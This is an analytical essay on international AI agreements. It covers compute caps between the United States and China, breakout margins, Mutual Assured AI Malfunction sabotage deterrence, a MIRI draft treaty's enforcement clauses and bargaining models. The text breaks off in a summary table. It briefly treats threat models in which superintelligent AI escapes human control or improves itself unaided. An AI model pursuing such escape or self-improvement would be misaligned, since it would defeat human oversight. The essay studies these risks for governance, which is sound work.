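# Sabotage Threats and Equal Compute Caps in International AI Agreements

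## Compute caps, breakout time and threats of sabotage

An international AI agreement would commit states to limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement. People who propose one mostly want to prevent a premature superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might escape human control or give one government overwhelming power over the others. Most proposed agreements would limit compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform.

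The United States and China hold very unequal amounts of compute. Suppose they negotiate the same cap on the size of training runs for both countries while the United States has about seven times China's compute. Chinese negotiators would still have to ask what happens if the United States abandons the agreement in its third year, with all those chips still running in American datacenters. They could insist that the United States give up chips until the two stocks match, accept the imbalance and trust the inspectors, or accept it because they believe they could disable an American project before it finished. Analysts disagree about whether the ability to sabotage a project makes unequal terms acceptable or removes the reason to negotiate equal ones.

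### Why agreements limit compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Any hardware with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

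A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing power, which negotiators can set on a single training run or on a state's whole stock of chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which have few other uses and come from a small number of firms, so inspectors can find and count them. Algorithms are harder to track because people can carry them out of a laboratory in their heads.

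Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training runs would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the scale that developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips. If those restrictions fail, the cap becomes less effective over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, which would allow more actors to break an agreement.

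### Breakout time and breakout margin

Arms controllers ask of any limit how quickly a cheat could get past it. For AI, breakout time is how long a state that abandons the agreement would need to get from permitted AI to the forbidden level. Detection time runs from the start of the attempt until the other parties know about it, and response time from then until they have done something that stops or offsets it. The breakout margin is what remains:

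breakout margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

An invented case shows how the terms fit together.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A secretly starts work on forbidden AI |
| 6 | State B detects the attempt |
| 10 | State B's response takes effect |
| 12 | State A would have reached the forbidden level |

The margin here is two months. If detection took nine months instead of six, the response would arrive a month too late. Verification, meaning the inspections, devices and records parties use to check on one another, widens the margin by shortening detection time, and lower limits widen it by lengthening breakout time.

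Breakout times also change while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who both halt work on more capable AI while their stocks of compute keep growing. Breakout in this model means the follower secretly catching up with the frozen leader, which differs slightly from reaching a forbidden level, but the subtraction is the same. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, even though neither side's permitted AI has changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The exact figures deserve little weight because Gan's inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that compute doubles every six months. The downward trend is more reliable, because it requires only that chips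 accumulate. A cap on the total stock of chips would slow or stop this decline, but a cap on the size of training runs would not.

### How large the gap is

The newest figures are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of such estimates, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The seven-to-one ratio comes from these figures. The gap seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press article on the same October release, reports that the United States took 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

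Other ways of counting give other ratios, so a negotiator could find one to support almost any demand. 何 reports that China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips rather than performance, because so many of its chips are weaker models. Its share by ownership is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Counting all computing capacity, not only the part suited to AI, narrows the gap to about two to one. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan as giving China 21 percent and the United States 46 percent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), in which the AI company argues for a longer American lead, cites an estimate that the United States would lead by roughly eleven to one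 if Washington tightens its export controls.

A government's capacity for breakout depends on the total performance of the chips it could get control of, so where chips are is a better guide than who owns them or how many there are. Even that total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of chips into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If an agreement started from declared stocks, neither side would fully believe the figures.

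### Three kinds of equality

Diplomats call equal terms "parity," but two states can be equal in the size of training run they may conduct, the total stock of chips they hold, or their breakout times. Equality in one does not ensure equality in the others.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives every party the same cap on each training run. While both sides comply, a state with seven times the chips can conduct seven times as many permitted runs. Once it leaves the agreement, it can put all those chips into one forbidden project. The United States would have plenty of chips for such a project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, so the US government would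 have to deal with only a few firms to pool compute.

Pooling can help the weaker side too. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that strength in AI depends on how much compute sits in a single project, and that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. So a national ratio of seven to one overstates the American advantage while American chips are split among competing firms. It no longer does so if the US government pools them as well, as a government seeking breakout would.

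Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how breakout time depends on compute. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a sevenfold compute advantage makes research about 2.6 times as fast. If the United States needed 12 months to break out, China, starting from equally good models and with a fixed stock of chips, would need about 32. If detection and response took ten months, as in the table above, the United States would have a margin of 22 months against a Chinese breakout, and China would have two against an American one. If both stocks kept growing at the rate Gan assumes, the Chinese breakout would take about 22 months. The United States would then still have several times China's margin under identical treaty terms.

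If both countries had equal stocks of chips, neither would gain an advantage by pooling them, but the United States would have to dismantle most of its chips or wait while China builds more. Equal stocks would not equalise breakout times, because a state with better models and algorithms starts closer to the forbidden level. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and good models now speed up the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic adds that algorithmic advances multiply the effect of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many compute-intensive experiments, so the advantage from an early lead in chips may remain after the chips are gone.

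Washington would have its own objection to equal compute stocks, because the terms that would reassure Beijing would also take away most of Washington's warning time. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Equal breakout times come closest to what both governments care about. They are also the hardest to write into an agreement, because inspectors can't count months the way they count chips, and they might require unequal caps, with the state that has the better models holding fewer chips. A September 2026 proposal, timed for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, borrows the idea of breakout time from the old Iran nuclear deal. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at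 least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help or that makes biological attacks possible. A pause that allows a stronger model with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allows a weaker model with twice as many. If somebody leaked a better algorithm, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level further. The author thinks unrestrained developers may be only one or two years from self-improving AI, so the plan would probably require destroying the most capable existing models.

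The target breakout time of two to three years includes a safety margin, on the reasoning that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months. This is a sensible way to protect the world against an unidentified cheat, but it works less well between two rivals, because each has its own chips and models and therefore its own breakout time. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, two states that believe they have parity at three years might actually have breakout times of one year and three years, and neither could prove it to the other.

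### Threats of sabotage

Early warning helps a state only if the state can respond. In Gan's model, the response is to restart one's own AI programme, which suits a leader, who would stay ahead, but puts a weaker state in a race it expects to lose. The threat to restart is credible only if the benefit exceeds the added cost and risk. In the baseline numbers, strategic control of the outcome is worth 4 units and a contested race ends in catastrophe 40 percent of the time, so the benefit is 0.6 × 4 × the share of control the state expects to win. Restarting also adds 0.6 units of development cost and 0.2 units of risk to everything else the state values. Gan gives each side half the control, so the benefit is 1.2 units, which exceeds the combined 0.8, but restarting is no longer worthwhile for a state whose share falls below a third. A state with a seventh of its rival's compute could easily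 expect less than that, in which case its threat to restart is not credible and early detection gains it little.

A state can respond to a rival's AI project with sabotage even if it has fewer chips than the rival. A sabotage threat is a stated or understood readiness to disable another state's AI project by covert, cyber or military means. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on such threats, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state bids for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the bid before it can succeed. They think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that the AI powers therefore already deter each other in this way. They also call for measures to keep this deterrence stable, including clear warnings about how a confrontation would escalate and more openness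 about what happens inside datacenters.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the two deter somewhat differently. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm it suffers in return will outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. Nuclear retaliation is punishment because it does not stop the first missiles from landing. Disabling an AI project is mostly denial, although wrecking datacenters would also hurt the economy that relied on them.

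Denial and punishment affect the risk from a compute gap in different ways. Denial lengthens breakout time. If sabotage set a 12-month attempt back by 18 months, the attempt would take 30 months, and the weaker state could count the extra 18 as margin. That margin would be smaller if the damage could be repaired quickly or if AI facilities were hardened, meaning dispersed, buried, guarded or isolated. Punishment is meant to deter a state from starting an attempt and doesn't change how long one would take, so it depends on the threatening state's will to carry out the threat and accept the consequences. It may also be weakest when it is most needed, because a government that expects superintelligence to protect it from retaliation has less reason to fear the threat.

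Views on unequal caps depend on how people judge these threats. One view is that sabotage threats back up a verified agreement, so the weaker state can accept its rival's larger stock of chips because it could stop a breakout once inspectors had found it. A second is that the threats replace negotiated equality, since a state that can disable any project it fears has little need to bargain over chips. AI 2040 proposes that the agreement make both powers vulnerable by placing each one's AI datacenters where the other could destroy them. Opponents of all three approaches argue that an agreement must hold without threats, through limits and inspections that leave each side enough time to respond peacefully.

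## The case that sabotage threats make unequal caps acceptable

A state that would lose a race to superintelligence might still be able to stop its rival's project. The argument that this makes unequal caps acceptable starts from MAIM and goes a few steps beyond the published theory.

### Why rivals would sabotage each other's projects

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival can dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and the system endangers every country if it doesn't. The government's survival is at risk either way, so it has a reason to act before the project finishes. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the main military advantage to be speed, because a state with superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing weapons faster than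 anyone else, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. They think no rival would trust a promise to use such a system peacefully.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a lead in AI would be so decisive, since American and Chinese models are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become enormous during an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. If they are right, unequal compute matters most at that stage, because the state with more chips can run more automated researchers.

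Governments could sabotage the frontier AI projects they fear because these projects are hard to protect. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow down any developer that tried.

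They also concede that poor information could lead a government to attack too early or to misjudge how far to go. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make that less likely:

- **An escalation ladder.** Governments would set out a sequence of responses, from covert interference through open cyberattacks to military strikes and wider hostilities, so that a state could back down at each step.
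- **Remote siting.** Large datacenters would stand far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
- **Transparency.** Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI.
- **No hardening.** States would leave their projects open to disruption, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences and remain vulnerable to each other.

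They also suggest off-switches that rivals would control jointly. Putting data centers in remote places and limiting how much they are hardened against attack makes a threat more believable, because an attack would kill fewer people and be more likely to succeed. For the same reasons, a nervous government would find it easier to order one.

### How threats could lead to an agreement

A government that halts its AI programme in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same takes a large risk. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would refuse such a bargain unless they had a way to detect violations and stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues had already dismissed moratoriums that have no threat of force behind them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that agreements relying on verification alone would become unstable if important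 states thought that others might suddenly defect. Inspectors can report that a datacenter has started a forbidden training run, but they may be unable to stop it.

Threats would also give governments a reason to set up inspections. If rivals might attack any suspicious project, a state gains from showing that its own projects are harmless, and its rivals gain from knowing which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted datacenter inspections and devices that verify where chips are, which could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage. Their minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they consider versions with verification and enforcement more stable. They hope deterrence will hold for some years while states build such a system.

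No AI agreement has yet tested this prediction, and threats could have the opposite effect. A rival reassured by a list of datacenters could also use it to choose targets, so a threatened government may prefer to hide its projects. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that evasion would also have drawbacks, because a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would use resources it could have put into research and would confirm its rivals' suspicions.

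Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could still steer a determined state towards safer ones. An agreement is a better answer, because a state that complies keeps the chips and permitted AI it might lose if it provoked an attack. A country with a large stock of chips has more to lose than a country with a small one.

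### From enforcement to unequal caps

Neither of the two works on MAIM discusses unequal caps. An argument for accepting them needs four claims:

1. The weaker state's main fear is that the stronger one will abandon the agreement and reach superintelligence before anyone can respond.
2. The weaker state could sabotage such an attempt even though it has much less compute.
3. A state that can stop an attempt does not need to be able to match it.
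4. The weaker state can therefore accept a shorter breakout margin than its rival has, along with the imbalance in chips that causes the difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the fear and maintain that capable states can sabotage frontier projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain this, but neither group says how much compute the saboteur would need. The claim that stopping a project can substitute for matching it and the conclusion about margins are both inferences from their work.

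Gan's model helps to show why a threat to sabotage could be credible when a threat to race is not. A state that expects only a third of the control in a contested race gains nothing by restarting its own programme when it catches a cheat, since it can expect 0.6 units of value either way. If sabotage could restore the pause, which is worth 1.9 units to this state, the state would gain from an attack as long as it lost less than 1.3 units from the attack and any retaliation.

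Sabotage could also give the weaker state more time. If China could delay an American breakout by 18 months, its margin in the earlier example would rise from two months to 20, close to the American margin of 22. The United States could presumably delay a Chinese breakout as well, so the two margins would remain unequal, but China would have enough time to respond usefully to a warning.

Parity also has problems, which strengthens the case for unequal terms. When two states have equally capable models and equal compute, a secret project immediately puts the cheat ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between such states can work only if the cheat needs a substantial lead before it can exploit that lead. If the lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress to build, cooperation is sustainable until about month 12 of a 36-month pause, compared with about month 19 for the unequal pair in the baseline.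 If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement between equals can't begin at the baseline cost of monitoring.

In the same model, however, sabotage may protect a victim better than it discourages a cheat, which weakens the argument. In the baseline, where each side expects half the control, the pause is worth 2.5 units to each, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1.0. A state that expects a race if it is caught will comply as long as it sees at least a 32 percent chance of timely detection. If sabotage merely ended the project and returned everyone to the pause, the cheat would lose only the 0.6 units of extra development cost and still end up with 1.9. The necessary chance of detection would then rise to about 54 percent, so inspections would have to be better. Damage to the datacenters would add to the cheat's losses, but it would have to add 0.9 units before sabotage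 deterred as well as a race does.

The claim about the weaker state's main fear is the most doubtful of the four. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities, and such a disadvantage could arise without a breakout. With seven times the chips, the United States could run several times as many copies of the permitted models in its companies, laboratories and armed forces. China could hardly threaten sabotage over conduct the agreement allows. A limit that kept permitted AI fairly weak would shrink this advantage, so the argument for unequal stocks is stronger for a strict agreement than for a generous one.

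### What makes a threat credible

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that MAIM does not reliably meet them. The biggest problem is the red line, the action that triggers a response. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example, but Abecassis considers this too late because a state might need very little time to turn such research into a decisive advantage. Developers also approach full automation gradually, as each new model does a little more of the work, so a rival might never find an obvious moment to act.

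Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model after interference, and that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never halted them. Those exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on their designers' assumptions. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security might accept a delay to get it.

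The plan to obtain inspections through threats is also circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot see, yet the threat is supposed to secure the inspections that would let it see violations. Abecassis thinks a state might have to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI to break the circle, which would look much more like blackmail. An agreement can avoid this problem because governments can exchange inspection rights when they sign, before anyone has to enforce a red line.

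The table sets the seven conditions against what an agreement could contribute.

| Condition for deterrence | Contribution of an agreement |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | Partial: early limits on compute help, but better algorithms could get around them |
| The deterring state can see violations | Substantial: declared facilities and inspectors |
| Both sides know where the red line is | Substantial: written thresholds |
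| The deterring state has the means to respond | Partial: chips in known places are easier to disable |
| The deterring state has the will to respond | Partial: agreed rules on when force is justified |
| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | Partial: early intervention leaves a cheat further from the prize |
| The deterred government weighs costs and benefits | Little: this depends on its leaders |

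An agreement helps most by making AI projects easier to observe. Abecassis recommends setting red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, even though this would delay some of the benefits of AI. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that milestones in compute, chips and datacenters probably do not reveal by themselves how far a project has advanced. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap have an easier job because they only need to establish how much compute a project uses, not how capable the resulting model is.

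Abecassis mostly considers two powers that threaten each other, and sets unequal relationships aside. Under unequal caps, the weaker state would have to meet the conditions on means and will against an opponent with greater resources.

### How the MIRI draft would enforce its limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns several of these conditions into legal text. It limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models to 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22, in writing and on site. A group of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could stay outside a monitored facility, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a datacenter with 100,000 H100s would pass it in under three hours. The limit on new runs is therefore physically hard for a small group with few chips to exceed, but holding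 a state with large datacenters to it depends on inspectors and on the response to any violation they report.

Parties would have 120 days to gather all larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues want this partly because inspectors can watch a few sites more easily than many, and partly because other states could more easily disable the chips if a party broke out. They expect the prospect of a successful attack to strengthen deterrence by denial.

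Enforcement would begin with a complaint, which the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. An Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Either could even block a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, although both would keep their own intelligence gathering and routine access to declared facilities. The council could discipline a smaller state, but it would be nearly useless in a dispute between its two members.

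The article on Protective Actions fills this gap. Any party with credible evidence that another state was pursuing superintelligence in violation of the draft could respond without the council's permission, by means ranging from cyber operations to military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other parties would agree not to treat a response within these limits as aggression or retaliate against it.

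A government whose datacenters are under attack may well ignore that last promise. The clause could still be useful before a crisis, because both governments would have agreed on what justifies force, and a limited attack would be less likely to look like the start of a general war. Scher and colleagues include the article because they consider deterrence central to making the agreement work, though they acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit.

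The draft also includes terms meant to stop a state from leaving with its compute advantage intact. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Under these terms, the United States could not leave with seven times China's compute, but a government determined to break out would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, so this clause also relies on the threat of force.

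The United States and China would face the same training limits and have equal vetoes and inspection rights. Other parties would have those vetoes and rights only if they joined the council. The two countries' chip stocks would remain unequal, because the draft does not cap them and lets large datacenters stay where they are, under their existing owners. The council could limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would prevent a rapid build-up but might also preserve much of the American lead in compute.

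Scher and colleagues do not argue that threats make this imbalance acceptable. They come closest when they consider getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips for safe uses, because they expect that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to deal with rogue states. They are relying on enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time. A coalition led by the United States and China could plausibly enforce limits on a small state, but it is much less certain that China could enforce them on the United States, as the case for unequal caps requires.

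### Whether both sides would have a backstop

A backstop makes an agreement safe for both sides only if each has one. The country with more compute may also have better intelligence, cyber defences and air defences, and its extra chips could help it improve all three. The United States might then be able to stop a Chinese breakout while China could not stop an American one, leaving China with both the shorter margin and the weaker protection. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a version of this danger, suggesting that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

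Failure would also be harder to recover from than in a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. A nuclear power that survives a first strike can retaliate, and that prospect discourages the strike. In the modeled race, the winner dominates in every domain, so the loser has no credible second strike. A weaker state that relied on sabotage would therefore have no other credible threat if the sabotage failed.

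The stronger state also needs protection from cheating. In Gan's model, a country that expects to do badly in a race also gains less from cooperation, which makes a secret breakout more tempting. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control rather than half, cooperation is sustainable only until about month 3, compared with month 19 in the baseline. An American government that accepted unequal caps as a favourable deal would therefore have to worry more about Chinese cheating.

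A defender of unequal caps can reply that each side needs only enough capacity for sabotage, which is easier to achieve than equal capacity. China would have to be able to delay an American project long enough to organise a wider response. It would not need to win a war or have better cyber forces. Much of its military power also does not depend on its stock of AI chips. An agreement could protect this capacity by forbidding both sides from hardening or dispersing their datacenters.

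The agreement could also create new ways to stop a breakout. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, and chips that would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. They leave both out of the draft's main text, which uses milder forms of deterrence. With such devices, the agreement would protect the weaker state, which would depend less on its armed forces. The devices would have to resist tampering by the state that holds the chips. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that ideal versions of such controls are two to five years away, and installing them would take more time.

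This reply is strongest for the United States and China. A third country with few chips and no way to disable a distant datacenter would have the same legal right to take Protective Actions but would have to rely on the United States or China to carry them out.

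## The case that sabotage threats replace negotiated equality

A government that could stop its rival from reaching superintelligence might accept fewer chips under an agreement. It might also decide that it could do without one. The argument for doing without has four steps:

1. A weaker state wants equal compute caps because it fears that its rival will make a dash for superintelligence.
2. A credible ability to sabotage the dash removes that fear, and the weaker state can acquire this ability without its rival's consent.
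3. Negotiated equality is costly, because the leader gives up its lead and both sides must accept inspection.
4. Neither government will pay that price for protection it already has, so talks about equal caps will stop or never begin.

No published author appears to defend the whole argument. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty, but they consider verified versions more stable and expect deterrence to lead governments towards agreements. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, restates the case for MAIM, which addresses whether great powers would forcibly stop a rival's project but not what they would still negotiate.

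*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, comes closest to describing the predicted outcome. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI progress stalls without any international cooperation because each government keeps its own AI weak enough not to provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher think this could happen by default if sabotage is easy, but they are very unsure how stable it would be and do not recommend it. Other work from MIRI attaches threats to a treaty. For example, *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's critique of MAIM, opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter.

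### Why a weaker state asks for equality

Fear of a dash is a good reason to want equal breakout times, but it does not fully explain why a state would want an equal stock of chips. Compute also brings wealth and military strength, and a state that falls behind in both will get worse terms in every later dispute. Fearon (1995) argues more generally in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it considerable leverage over American policy.

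China could face this kind of peace even if the United States never made a dash, because a larger stock of chips would let American diplomats bargain over trade or Taiwan from a stronger position each year. A Chinese threat to sabotage ordinary commercial datacenters would hardly be credible. Sabotage threats could therefore replace an agreement on breakout times more easily than an agreement on equal stocks.

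### Whether a state can protect itself alone

Barnett and Scher think the stability of their scenario depends on how well states can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take. A rival can influence all three by moving work to secret or hardened sites and improving its algorithms. For the scenario to last, security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. A government thinking only of its own safety would not choose that level of security.

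Sabotage may also become harder with use. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each side will run out of methods as the other repairs the weaknesses they exposed. They also ask whether early agreements could keep AI development from moving to secret or hardened sites, for example by banning datacenters in bunkers or submarines or by jointly tracking all AI chips. Such agreements would help preserve the threat of sabotage, but they would again require the rival's consent.

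A state may also be unable to show its rival what it can do. Fearon describes how Japan, before its war with Russia in 1904, knew much better than the Russians how the two armies compared. Russian leaders thought Japan was weak and refused to make concessions. Japan could not correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims and because explaining its war plan would have helped them defeat it. Similarly, if a government described the flaw it planned to exploit in a rival's AI project, the rival could fix it. China's leaders might feel safe because they knew they could sabotage an American project, while American leaders who did not know this started a dash anyway. China would then have lost its reason to negotiate, even though its threat had not restrained the United States.

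An advantage that will not last creates a further danger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies bargaining between states whose relative power is changing. The state that is gaining power would like to promise generous terms later, but once it is stronger it will have every reason to break the promise. Negotiation fails when the expected shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, with patient governments, the declining state fights now if

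D × (1 − d) > d

where D is the expected fall in its chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If fighting destroys 20 percent, the state will fight now when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

Suppose China believed it had a 60 percent chance of stopping an American project today, but only a 30 percent chance once the United States had buried its datacenters. The 30-point drop would exceed the threshold, so China would do better to attack before the datacenters were buried. The comparison is rough, because the winner in Powell's model takes everything, while a successful saboteur only prevents a loss. Still, a government that expects to lose its ability to sabotage has a reason to use it early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory directly to superintelligence and attributes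 much of the risk of pre-emptive war to commitment problems like this one.

### What equality and sabotage each cost

The claim that inspection is risky for the inspected state has good support. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) identify the danger of being monitored as the main reason states spend heavily on weapons instead of negotiating the same outcome and saving the money. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center seminar summary of Vaynman's work, adds that information used to verify an agreement can also expose other military capabilities or targets.

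But the datacenters of a government under sabotage threats are already partly exposed. Its rival is spying on them, and the stable forms of MAIM require openness about them. Inspectors would add to that exposure, but less than if the datacenters were secret and secure.

The threat of sabotage would also make the leader's advantage less valuable. If China could wreck any American bid for superintelligence, the United States could not use its extra chips to gain dominance, so it would give up less by agreeing to equal limits. The chips' commercial and military uses might still be reason enough to keep them. Even so, two steps of the argument conflict, because the better sabotage works, the less the leading state gives up by accepting equality.

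Sabotage also costs money. Powell points out that many models of war leave out the cost of arming. When he includes it, a state may prefer fighting to deterring its enemy indefinitely, even though deterrence would work. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953 that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready to inflict greater losses at a moment's notice, but that the endless expense might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

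Two AI powers relying on sabotage would each have to keep searching for new weaknesses as the other repaired old ones. Barnett and Scher think that learning to build advanced AI safely could take decades. Over such a period, maintaining the threats might well be a greater burden than carrying out inspections.

### How a fallback changes the bargain

Even when an agreement would benefit both sides, each wants the best terms it can get. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this observation to the economist Thomas Schelling. How hard a state can push depends on what it can expect if the talks fail.

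Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. A state with a better chance of winning would demand more, but a deal would still be possible because war wastes money they could share. But if both states are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

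A stronger fallback can therefore improve a state's terms or end the talks. The talks fail when the two fallbacks together are worth more than the agreement. An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for compute caps. The United States and China are dividing 100 units of permitted compute. Each unit is worth one point to the country that holds it, and each country loses four points to inspection. A country will sign only if its share is worth at least four points more than its fallback.

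**Illustration 1. Sabotage moves the caps towards parity.** Without sabotage, failed talks lead to a race in which the United States expects 66 points and China expects 6. The expense and danger of the race account for the other 28 of the 100 points. China would accept a cap of at least 10 units and the United States a cap of at least 70, so China's cap could be from 10 to 30. If they share the gain from agreeing equally, the American cap is 80 and the Chinese cap is 20.

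Now suppose that China can sabotage American projects. Failed talks would lead to attacks on both sides, leaving the United States with 36 points and China with 26. China's cap could then be anywhere from 30 to 60, and sharing the gain equally gives caps of 55 for the United States and 45 for China. The ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.2:1.

**Illustration 2. Sabotage ends the talks.** China has the same ability to sabotage, but both governments find the threats so convincing that neither starts a dash and nobody attacks. Without an agreement, the United States expects 60 points and China expects 34. To sign, they would need 64 and 38 points respectively, a total of 102, but there are only 100 to divide.

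| If talks fail | US fallback | China's fallback | Least China would accept | Most the US would allow China | Caps (US / China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without sabotage | 66 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 80 / 20 |
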